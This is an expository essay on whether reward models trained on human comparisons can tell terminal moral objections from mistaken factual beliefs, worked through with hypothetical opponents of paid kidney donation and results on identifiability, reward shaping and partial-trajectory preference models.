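# Can preference learning tell terminal moral commitments from mistaken instrumental beliefs?

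## Terminal, instrumental and protected values

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people value to their choices, ratings or comparisons. To train chatbots, AI developers have people compare pairs of answers, fit a function that scores answers (a reward model) to those comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The data record which options people chose, but not why. Someone may reject an option because they object to it in itself, or because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it does harm. The difference matters a good deal for moral values, some of which people say they would not trade for anything.

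One example is a person who opposes paying people to donate a kidney. US law has banned such payment since 1984. When *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed American opinion on the ban, Iran was the only country without one. About 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney at the time, and the average wait was around four and a half years. Reason's *People get paid for blood, plasma, and drug trials* made the case for payment again in September 2026.

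This person might say no for two reasons that people often confuse. In *What Money Can't Buy*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) called them coercion and corruption. On the coercion view, a peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family does not really consent, because poverty forces the sale. On the corruption view, selling a body part is degrading in itself, so it is wrong for rich and poor alike. If nobody were poor, only the corruption objection would remain.

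People can use the same slogan, such as "bodies are not for sale", for different reasons. *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (Sandel, 2013) describes people who object that kidney sales encourage everyone to see bodies as collections of spare parts. This objection is partly a forecast about attitudes, which could be wrong. Others think that transplanting an organ from one person to another violates the body's integrity, in which case they should oppose kidney donation too. Below, "bodies are not for sale" means the conviction that the sale itself is wrong, whatever its consequences.

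### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind chatbot training, set out the standard method. It assumes that each option has a hidden score, s, and that the chance of a person picking option A over option B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Equal scores give a 50% chance of picking A. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the gaps between scores.

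Suppose the opponent of kidney payments faces many choices between the present ban and some scheme of payment, and picks the ban 88% of the time. The model then scores the ban 2 points above payment, and that difference is its only information about this person's view. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert makes a similar complaint about chatbots, that one number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's culture and psychology.

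*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality, the more general model that most researchers in the field use. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β runs from zero (random choice) to infinity (perfect choice). With two options and β set to 1, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with expected utilities as the scores. An expected utility combines how good the person thinks each outcome would be with how likely they think it is, so a low score for kidney payments could come from the person's values or their beliefs.

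### Value for its own sake and value as a means

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because they believe it leads to something else they value. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx illustrates the difference with a passage from David Hume, in which a man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason when asked why he hates pain.

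De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, puts this into a formula. The total value V that a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that the person thinks o affects. Impact compares the person's prospects with o and without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(not x)P(not x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|not o) + V(not x)P(not x|not o)]

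A little algebra turns this into something easier to read:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|not o)]

In words, it is how much x matters to the person, multiplied by how much they think o changes the probability of x. The probabilities are the person's own, so a false belief affects the sum in the same way as a true one. They must also be causal. If frail people get more flu shots, vaccination and flu may be correlated in the records, but that is no reason to think the shot causes flu.

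De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. She doesn't value being vaccinated in itself, so r(vaccinated) is zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and puts her risk at 20% without the shot and 5% with it. The impact is −100 × (0.05 − 0.20), or +15, which is the shot's whole value to her. That value would fall to zero if she were already immune, since the shot would make no difference to her risk, or if she came to believe, wrongly, that the vaccine does nothing. Her attitude to the flu would not have changed in either case.

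The same calculation applies to payment for kidneys. Two opponents of payment might both think it would lead to more transplants and value that at +1.

- One has no objection to payment as such. She rates the exploitation of poor donors at −6 and thinks payment makes it 50 percentage points more likely, which contributes −3. Her total is −2.
- The other expects no exploitation at all but thinks selling a kidney is wrong in itself, so r is −3. His total is also −2.

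Both pick the ban 88% of the time. Now suppose they both learn, on good evidence, that a certain scheme exploits nobody. Her total rises to +1 and she picks payment 73% of the time, while his stays where it was. A reward model fitted to their earlier choices would have given them identical scores and would have no basis for predicting that they would part company. (Her objection rests on a terminal value too, of course. She cares about exploitation, and what the evidence removes is the link between exploitation and payment.)

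De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem comes from the usual way of representing values. A utility function ranks outcomes and may record how much better one is than another, but it doesn't record why someone values them. It can show that Miriam values both the shot and being free of flu, but not that she values the shot because it helps her avoid flu. A system that sees her get the shot may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no reason to stop favouring flu shots once she was immune, and it couldn't infer that she might also want to keep away from a coughing colleague.

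### Values that people refuse to trade

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) named a class of values that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. A person who holds a protected value says they would not give it up for any benefit. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes this in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution between goods, so that no sum of money makes up for even a small loss of forest. Psychologists usually identify these values by asking people about them. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without consent, and asked whether each was acceptable if the benefits were great enough or never acceptable. On average, 57% of the answers were "never".

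That measures what people endorse, which may differ from how they behave. Baron and Leshner point out that someone who says they would never trade life for money may still cross a busy road to pick up a large cheque.

The definition does not include the reason for the refusal. Baron and Spranca theorize that protected values come from deontological rules, meaning rules about which acts are right or wrong apart from their results. If they are correct, most protected values are terminal. But that has to be shown case by case, because terminal and instrumental values can each be protected or unprotected.

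| Combination | Opposing kidney payments | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal and protected | Selling a kidney is wrong in itself, and no number of extra transplants could justify it | Refusing to own shares in a company that destroys forests, at any profit, even if the purchase would change nothing |
| Terminal and tradeable | Selling a kidney is wrong in itself, but saving enough lives would outweigh the wrong | Liking the taste of vegetables better than ice cream, but eating the ice cream for $5 |
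| Instrumental and protected | Payment might do good in some cases, but nobody can reliably tell a willing seller from a desperate one, so the law should never allow it | Never committing an act of terrorism, because people who think they have found a justified case are wrong |
| Instrumental and tradeable | Payment exploits some poor donors, but enough extra transplants would make up for it | Getting a flu shot, unless the clinic is too far away |

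A value can be both instrumental and protected. Baron and Leshner trace this combination to utilitarian philosophers since John Stuart Mill, who held that all goods can in principle be weighed against each other but that people should still keep some rules without exception. The argument applies where real exceptions are rare and hard to recognise. For example, most political terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, and in hindsight essentially none of them were right, so a person does better never to resort to terrorism, even when it seems justified. In one of Baron and Leshner's surveys, respondents gave this kind of reason in 9% of cases.

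A person who follows an absolute rule against organ sales only to protect desperate sellers will keep refusing however many transplants the sales would provide, just like someone who thinks the sales are wrong in themselves whatever the benefit. But a reliable way to screen out desperate sellers would remove her reason for the rule. Someone with a terminal but tradeable objection would still object after screening, though he would accept the sales for enough transplants. Correcting a factual belief (an information test) is therefore a different test from raising the stakes (a trade-off test), and the result of one does not settle the other.

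Elias and colleagues asked 2,666 American adults to choose between the current system and a paid one at five levels of supply, from no extra transplants up to enough to meet the whole annual need. About 21% opposed payment at every level and 46% supported it at every level. Another 18% moved from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose, so they were clearly willing to trade their objection for more transplants. The 21% who always opposed payment may hold a protected value, but Elias and colleagues' model also allows for a dislike of payment that is finite but larger than any gain the survey offered.

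These percentages don't show why people opposed the systems. To find out, Elias and colleagues had half the respondents rate the systems on separate scales, including one for whether a system exploits donors and one for whether it violates human dignity. The strongest concern in the ratings was unfairness in who gets the organs. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid the donor than when a public agency did. Someone who objects to that unfairness need not think that selling organs is wrong in itself, and could drop the objection if a public agency paid.

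### Why a learner needs to know

Instrumental values should move when the facts do, and terminal values need not. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, make the practical point with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant looks on. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is eating them for her health and would love ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. (Whether an assistant should ever act on what a person would want with better information, as with de Font-Reaulx's smoker who thinks smoking is nearly harmless, is a further question.)

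A system that mistakes a person's means for ends may never reach those ends, even if the mistake is slight. Marklund and colleagues show this with a small example. An agent can be in one of three states. Waiting earns 0, an intermediate step earns −1, and the goal earns a large reward, M. Getting from waiting to the intermediate step takes a long time, and after each visit to the goal the agent has to go back to waiting. The best policy is to keep moving through the cycle. Suppose, however, that the learned reward for the intermediate step is M/20 instead of −1. The agent then maximizes its learned reward by staying at the intermediate step and collecting M/20 every turn, because each trip to the goal would mean another long wait. It never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing between means and ends, however slight,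 has this result once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a learned reward could become mixed in this way. When people compare single steps partly by where those steps lead, the standard fitting method recovers total value, V in de Font-Reaulx's notation, and treats it as r. The example is artificial, and they leave a theorem for more realistic settings to later work. The people in their model have accurate beliefs about where each step leads, but the opponent of kidney payments may not. If an assistant mistook her fear of exploitation for an objection to payment itself, it would keep steering her away from a scheme that exploits no one.

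## Why choices alone cannot separate a belief from a value

Like the two opponents of kidney payments above, Ann and Ben object equally strongly for different reasons, but this time one of them is also wrong about the facts. A government plans to pay kidney donors, and each of them votes to approve or reject the plan. Both value the extra transplants at +5 and the exploitation of poor donors at −10. Ann has no objection to payment as such, but she thinks exploitation is 80% likely. Ben thinks it is only 10% likely, but he also objects to payment in itself, at −7. Their scores for the plan come out the same:

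- Ann: 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −3
- Ben: 5 − 7 + 0.1 × (−10) = −3

If rejecting the plan scores 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each of them a 5% probability of approving it. Even if each voted a million times, their records would differ only by chance.

If a good study then convinces them both that the true risk is 10%, Ann moves to 5 − 1 = +4 and has a 98% chance of approving. Ben already believed the risk was 10%, so he stays at −3.

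Many other people would also score the plan at −3. If b is the probability that someone assigns to exploitation, and r is the value they put on payment in itself, the score is −3 whenever r = 10b − 8. Someone certain of exploitation would have an r of +2, which means they somewhat like payment in itself. Someone who expects no exploitation would have an r of −8. More votes would give a more precise estimate of the score, but would not show which combination of b and r produced it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, so the score is identifiable from votes on this plan, but b and r are not.

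Increasing the plan's benefit doesn't reveal Ann's and Ben's reasons. If the plan brought in enough extra kidneys to double the benefit to +10, both would score it +2 and approve it 88% of the time. A trade-off test would show only that both are willing to trade.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing people in many more situations is not enough on its own to separate beliefs from values. They split a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Ann's mistaken 80% belongs to her planner, and Ben's −7 belongs to his reward function. The learner observes only behaviour,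 but Armstrong and Mindermann assume it is given what the person would do in every possible situation.

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. To prove this, they pick the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So a learner cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, however much it sees. As a result, whatever an assistant does for the person, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the assistant's shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

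A planner that ignores values is a silly explanation, and the natural response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applied to Ben, their three troublesome explanations are:

- Ben values nothing, and votes as he does by rote.
- Ben values doing exactly what he does, and is perfectly good at it.
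- Ben values doing anything other than what he does, and always picks the worst option by his own lights.

Given a program for Ben's behaviour, each of the three silly explanations takes only a few more lines to write. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because running any explanation produces the behaviour, so these three are close to the shortest possible. Another explanation reverses all of Ben's values and has him pick whatever scores worst. It predicts the same votes as the correct explanation and is barely longer, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to think that Ben hates exploitation rather than loves it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

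Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. It would have to account for why, for instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is suggestive at best, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a long sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, it would be only slightly shorter than its mirror image, and a different choice of programming language could reverse the difference.

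The problem arises even without absurd planners. Ann and Ben both reason well from their own beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example of the same kind. A woman holds a full house that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. If she wants money, she is trusting the cards and expects to win. If she wants to seduce him by letting him win a big pot, she is trusting his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under either. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice one could find out which she wants by watching her play when she knows what he holds, since that fixes her belief.

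### Counting the unknowns

Economists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer what people want from their choices over time. Both fields describe a person by the reward of each action in each situation, the person's beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor for how much later rewards count.

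A small example shows how far choice data fall short of separating beliefs from values. Suppose someone can be in any of 10 situations and has two options in each.

- Unlimited observation yields 10 numbers, the chance of picking the first option in each situation.
- There are 20 unknown rewards, one for each option in each situation.
- For each of those 20 pairs, the person has beliefs about which of the 10 situations comes next. That takes nine numbers per pair, or 180 in all.
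- The discount factor makes one more.

That leaves 201 unknowns and 10 observations. Even if all the beliefs and the discount factor were given, the learner would have to infer 20 rewards from 10 observations.

Part of this shortfall has a well-known form, called reward shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and change the rewards as follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

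Here s is the present situation, a the action, s′ a possible next situation, p the person's belief about how likely s′ is, and β the discount factor. The person expects to gain h on entering each situation and loses the same amount on leaving it. Over a whole course of action these gains and losses cancel, except for the loss on leaving the starting situation, which is the same whatever the person does. So r and r′ lead to identical behaviour.

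Shaping can turn an instrumental objection into a terminal one. In Ann's case, suppose we ignore discounting and let h be −10 for the situation where exploitation has occurred and 0 everywhere else. The reward for payment changes from +5 to 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −3, and the reward for exploitation changes from −10 to −10 + 10 = 0. According to the new reward function, Ann dislikes payment in itself and does not mind exploitation. This function fits every vote she cast while she believed the risk was 80%. Once she learns that the risk is 10%, it still assigns payment −3, but the correct value is +4.

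Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the prediction can be wrong by any amount. They let rewards depend on both the action and its outcome. Many kinds of data then determine only an action's average reward, so a learner can move reward from one outcome to another and still fit the data, as long as the average stays the same. In the table below, all three rows fit Ann's votes at a risk of 80%.

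| Payment with exploitation | Payment without exploitation | Score at 80% risk | Score at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +5 | −3 | +4 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | −11 | −3 | −10 |

The top row is Ann, and the middle row is the shaped version of her. The bottom row describes someone who minds payment more when it exploits nobody, which is hard to believe but consistent with the votes. We could fill in a row that fits the votes for any number in the last column.

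Skalse and colleagues found that for most kinds of data this ambiguity is harmless to a system that only has to choose the best action in the same environment it learned from. An assistant that votes on Ann's behalf while she still believes the risk is 80% can use any row of the table. The choice of row matters when the risk changes, or when Ann finds out that she was wrong about it.

### Tennis players who want to win

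Conversely, a learner that knows what someone wants can work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust's example is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether top professionals aim their serves well. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server wants to win, and estimated from match records how often serves to the receiver's left, right and body succeed. They then calculated the best serve for every score. By their estimate, if Rafael Nadal had served this way against Novak Djokovic, and Djokovic had not adapted, Nadal would have won 91.5% of his service games instead of 71%.

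Since the players presumably wanted to win, Anderson and colleagues could ask what beliefs would make the players' serves sensible. They concluded that the players' main problem was mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and that the players made close to the best choices given those beliefs. But even with a known goal, the beliefs a learner infers depend on how far ahead people are assumed to plan. A model in which servers plan for the whole game implied beliefs that were too pessimistic, and the data nearly always rejected it. In most cases, a model in which servers think only about the current point fitted best.

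Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used records from the same volunteer project but made the opposite assumption, that players are perfect maximizers. He found that most players serve more cautiously than is best for winning the point, and he interpreted their caution as a taste for winning points in long rallies. On his estimates, 119 of 151 players have this taste, but it is statistically distinguishable from zero for only 76 of them. Acting on this taste costs a player about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

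The two studies concern different decisions (direction and risk), so they don't contradict each other. But each found the explanation that its assumptions had left open. Anderson and colleagues fixed the values and found mistaken beliefs, while Dupuy ruled out mistakes and found an intrinsic value. A player who overestimates the danger of a fault would also serve too cautiously. Dupuy supports his reading by noting that players talk about enjoying the game, and that top players spend about 90% of their practice time on rallies even though servers win some 45% of their points on unreturned serves. The practice time could be as ambiguous as the serves, since players may believe that rallies decide matches.

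It is reasonable to assume that tennis players want to win, but there is no equally safe assumption about why someone opposes payment for kidneys.

### What would settle it

The proofs apply to learning from behaviour alone, so they don't rule out that a learner that knows or assumes more could separate beliefs from values. But some of the usual assumptions make the separation harder. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A learner that assumes this will mistake the effect of every false belief for a value. For Ann, it would put her estimate of exploitation at 10%, solve 5 + r − 1 = −3, and get r = −7, which is exactly Ben's objection.

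Another common assumption is that the reward of one option in each situation is already known. In the small case above, this supplies 10 of the 20 rewards, and a learner that also knows the beliefs and the discount factor can calculate the rest. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly but may fail when conditions change. A model can always fit the choices perfectly by setting the reward of each option to the logarithm of how often the person picks it.

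Data from different environments are more promising. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. In terms of the table, a learner that sees Ann score payment at −3 when the risk is 80% and at +4 when it is 10% can discard every row except the first. But this requires knowing what she believed each time. Suppose the government starts screening donors, exploitation becomes rare, and Ann never hears about it. She will go on voting no, and a learner that assumes she knows about the screening will conclude that she objects to payment itself. (Some learning methods estimate beliefs and values together, which takes further assumptions about how people form beliefs.)

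A learner can also ask about complete outcomes, which leaves people nothing to predict. Given a choice between the ban and a scheme that exploits nobody, Ann would score the scheme at +5 and pick it 99% of the time. Ben would score it at −2 and pick it 12% of the time. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons of this sort, covering every possible course of events, whole or partial, determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. The proof relies on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly and on people judging the outcome as described. Someone who doubts that any scheme could avoid exploitation may not judge it that way.

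People may be judging decisions rather than outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car. In one it speeds towards a brick wall, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard method adds up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the first, where nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare how good the decisions were, and this predicted their human subjects' choices better. They also proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one, whereas the standard model can fail to. But their model assumes that people recognise a good decision, and Ann votes against a plan that is good by her own values.

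Correcting a belief and observing the response separated Ann from Ben. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers this case too, because a person's behaviour includes what they do after reading a study. A planner that makes Ann agree with whatever she read last would explain her change of vote equally well. An information test must therefore assume that the study changed her estimate of exploitation but not her values, and that she acts sensibly on her estimates. This assumption is much weaker than rational expectations, because it allows her initial estimate to be wrong. Whether real people respond this way is an empirical question.

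### How people read each other

An obvious objection is that people tell beliefs from values every day. A friend of Ann and Ben could probably say which of them is worried about exploitation and which finds the whole idea repugnant, and other friends would often agree. If people can do this, the proofs may matter little in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people who agree about each other's motives must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. On this view, the friend starts with a good idea of what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. A machine with the same starting assumptions could presumably do as well. That would solve the problem for many everyday choices. For example, the machine could infer that a man patting his pockets at his front door wants his keys.

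But agreement is weaker evidence when people share an assumption, because they will also share the errors it causes. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Similar differences seem likely in moral disputes, although neither study was about them.

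A shared assumption about why people reject the plan does not let an observer tell Ann from Ben. Suppose an observer knows that 70% of the people who reject the plan are like Ann and 30% are like Ben, and then sees a stranger vote no. Ann and Ben are equally likely to vote no, so the odds that the stranger is like Ann stay at 70 to 30, even after a thousand votes. An observer who attributes every rejection to fear of exploitation will be right 70% of the time and wrong about everyone like Ben.

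The friend does better than this because, besides seeing each other's votes, friends ask each other for reasons, know what the other person has read, and see how they react to the news. If the stranger reads the study, believes it and votes again, a yes raises the chance that they are like Ann from 70% to 98%, and a no lowers it to 4%.

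## Learning methods that model a person's beliefs

A learner that keeps a single score for each option cannot record that Ann and Ben reject payment for different reasons. Several methods model beliefs separately from values. They don't overturn the impossibility results, because each assumes something about how beliefs and values combine to produce a choice. Some of these assumptions fit people like Ann and Ben much better than others.

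### Three ways to score a clip

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the usual set-up, in which people compare two clips of behaviour. Each clip is part of a longer sequence of situations and actions, so people may judge it partly by what they expect to happen next. The paper compares three rules for scoring a clip. In the formulas, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and s_T is the situation in which the clip ends.

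- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the clip, Σ r(s_t, a_t). This is the standard rule, and it ignores everything after the clip.
- Cumulative advantage is the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) over the clip. V(s) is the total future reward from situation s for someone who acts as well as possible, and Q(s, a) is the total if they take action a first. The best available action scores 0 and any other scores less. Knox and colleagues had this rule in mind when they proposed that people judge decisions.
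- Bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards plus whatever the person expects after the clip ends, Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T). Here V is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong.

The gap between the two clips' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that it stands on the second square of a seven-square corridor. The treasure is on the seventh square and is worth 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

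| Rule and belief | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever the person believes | −1 | −2 | A, 73% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the left wall is solid | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B, 88% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A, 95% of the time |

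The partial return model predicts that everyone will prefer A, which would be an odd preference for someone who thinks A takes the robot away from the treasure. The bootstrapped return model lets the preference depend on what the person believes about the wall.

Now suppose the wall is solid but the person thinks it isn't, and so prefers A. Cumulative advantage predicts this choice just as well. The person believes moving left is the best action, so A scores 0 and B scores −3, and the gap is again 3. But the learner uses the true layout when it infers rewards from these advantages. In a corridor with a solid wall, moving left makes sense only if there is something good on the left. The learner therefore puts a large reward there, and a robot trained on that reward would keep pushing against the wall. The same mistake made Ann look like Ben when a learner assumed that her beliefs were accurate.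 A learner that uses bootstrapped return can instead assign a high V to the left end and leave the reward with the treasure.

Partial return has caused similar trouble in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave credit for promising positions, so the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

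### What the Alignment Theorem proves

A learner can estimate rewards and expectations separately because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same situation, V cancels out and the choice depends on r alone. The learner can then infer V from choices between clips with different endings.

This also limits reward shaping, which earlier turned Ann's fear of exploitation into an objection to payment without changing any votes. If a learner shaped r by some function h and subtracted h from V to compensate, every clip's score would fall by the value of h at the clip's starting point, so comparisons between clips with different starting points would reveal the change.

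Marklund and Van Roy's theorem rests on two axioms. The reward axiom is that the person ranks complete futures, and gambles over them, by the expected total of some reward function. The alignment axiom is that the person has some beliefs about how events unfold, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the gamble that starts with that clip and continues as they expect. These beliefs can be wrong to any degree, and the learner doesn't need to know what they are.

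If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all of the person's preferences between clips. In every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does, so a learner can recover the person's goals from their preferences between short clips without knowing their beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a simulated grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one of them thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. That person therefore believed every corner was close to the goal, and chose differently between clips. The learner recovered the same reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the least rewarding square is 0 and the most rewarding is 1.

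That is 600 comparisons per square, from simulated people who followed the assumed rule exactly. The estimate may not be accurate enough either, since an error about half that size kept the agent from its goal in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. Learning was also much slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied V by 2, 4 or 8. If this carries over to moral questions, values will be hardest to learn from people who expect the most dramatic consequences. Comparing only clips that end in the same place removed most of this difficulty.

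The learner may also be wrong about which rule people follow. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether it would still recover the person's goals from unlimited data:

| The person uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
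| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails when people judge decisions and have false beliefs. Knox and colleagues' experiment favoured cumulative advantage over partial return, but it is weak evidence for choosing between cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return. Their subjects compared clips from a task without chance events, where those two rules make identical predictions whenever both clips start in the same place.

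### Applying the method to payment for kidneys

To use bootstrapped return on Ann and Ben, we can replace the clips with short written scenarios that stop at different points. Some end when payment begins, and others go on to say whether it exploited anyone. With the ban at 0, the scores are:

| Scenario | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Payment begins | −3 | −3 |
| Payment begins and exploits donors | −5 | −12 |
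| Payment begins and exploits nobody | +5 | −2 |

The longer scenarios tell Ann from Ben, as complete outcomes did earlier. Together with the unfinished one, they also reveal what each of them believes. Ann's −3 for the unfinished scenario lies 80% of the way from +5 down to −5, so she must think exploitation is 80% likely. Ben's −3 lies 10% of the way from −2 to −12. (All the scenarios start from the same decision, so the learner has to assume that people expect nothing further once a scenario has said whether anyone was exploited.)

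This works only because the model's description of the world lists payment and exploitation separately. If the description had a single entry for "a paid scheme", the learner would get −3 for both people and could not split it between payment and exploitation. Marklund and Van Roy call it a strong assumption that rewards depend only on what the description records. The assumption is demanding in ethics, where an objection may depend on whether the seller was desperate, who profits, or whether the kidney was a gift. For example, a description that recorded only the number of transplants would not distinguish a sale from a donation.

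Separate entries for two features aren't enough if the features always occur together in the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on more than 50,000 comparisons, with all the relevant information in the description. One robot had to feed a patient. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so "further towards the back of the head" predicted the preferences about as well as "closer to the mouth". The reward model predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but it gave its highest scores for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Similarly, if every paid scheme in the data exploits donors, a learner can attribute the choices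 to payment or to exploitation and predict them equally well. It needs examples of payment without exploitation, which opponents of payment may think impossible.

The reward axiom also fails for some people. Ben satisfies it, because enough extra transplants would outweigh his −7. Someone who would refuse payment no matter how many transplants it made possible violates it. A learner would have to represent that refusal as a large negative number, which a still larger benefit could outweigh.

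The alignment axiom also requires the person to think that nothing in a clip permanently changes the world. That is reasonable for a robot moving around a grid, but many protected values concern losses that people consider permanent, such as the felling of an old-growth forest. The theorem ranks futures by total reward without discounting for delay, so a loss that continues forever outweighs every temporary gain. Someone who accepts that ranking and thinks the forest will never grow back would refuse to trade it for any temporary benefit. They might refuse even if they valued the forest only for the clean water it provides and would change their mind on learning that forests recover.

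Finally, Ann may judge the decision instead of the result. Suppose she reads that payment began and exploited nobody, and thinks, "They were lucky, but it was still reckless." She gives this scenario −3, and gives the one with exploitation −3 too, because the decision was the same. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return will infer that she doesn't mind exploitation and put −8 on payment itself, since the extra transplants are worth +5 to her. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is put, so the wording of the instructions may matter as much as the choice of formula.

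### Working out false beliefs from behaviour

Often a learner can't ask people to compare scenarios and has only their actions to learn from. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs and degree of impatience. It calculates how likely each would be to act as observed, and combines this with how plausible each was before the actions were observed.

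In one example, a man takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route. The program treats his route as evidence that he likes noodles a lot if he was confident that the noodle shop was open, but as no evidence either way if he knew it was closed. Evans and colleagues also asked 40 people to explain the man's route, and their top three kinds of explanation were the same as the program's.

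Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. Where behaviour is ambiguous, the method depends on its starting assumptions. Suppose the program is given Ann's votes and starts by assuming that every risk estimate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, as is every value, over a wide range, that she might place on payment in itself. Even after a million votes, its average estimates will be a 50% risk and a value of −3 on payment itself, which describe neither Ann nor Ben. The program would, however, report how uncertain these estimates were.

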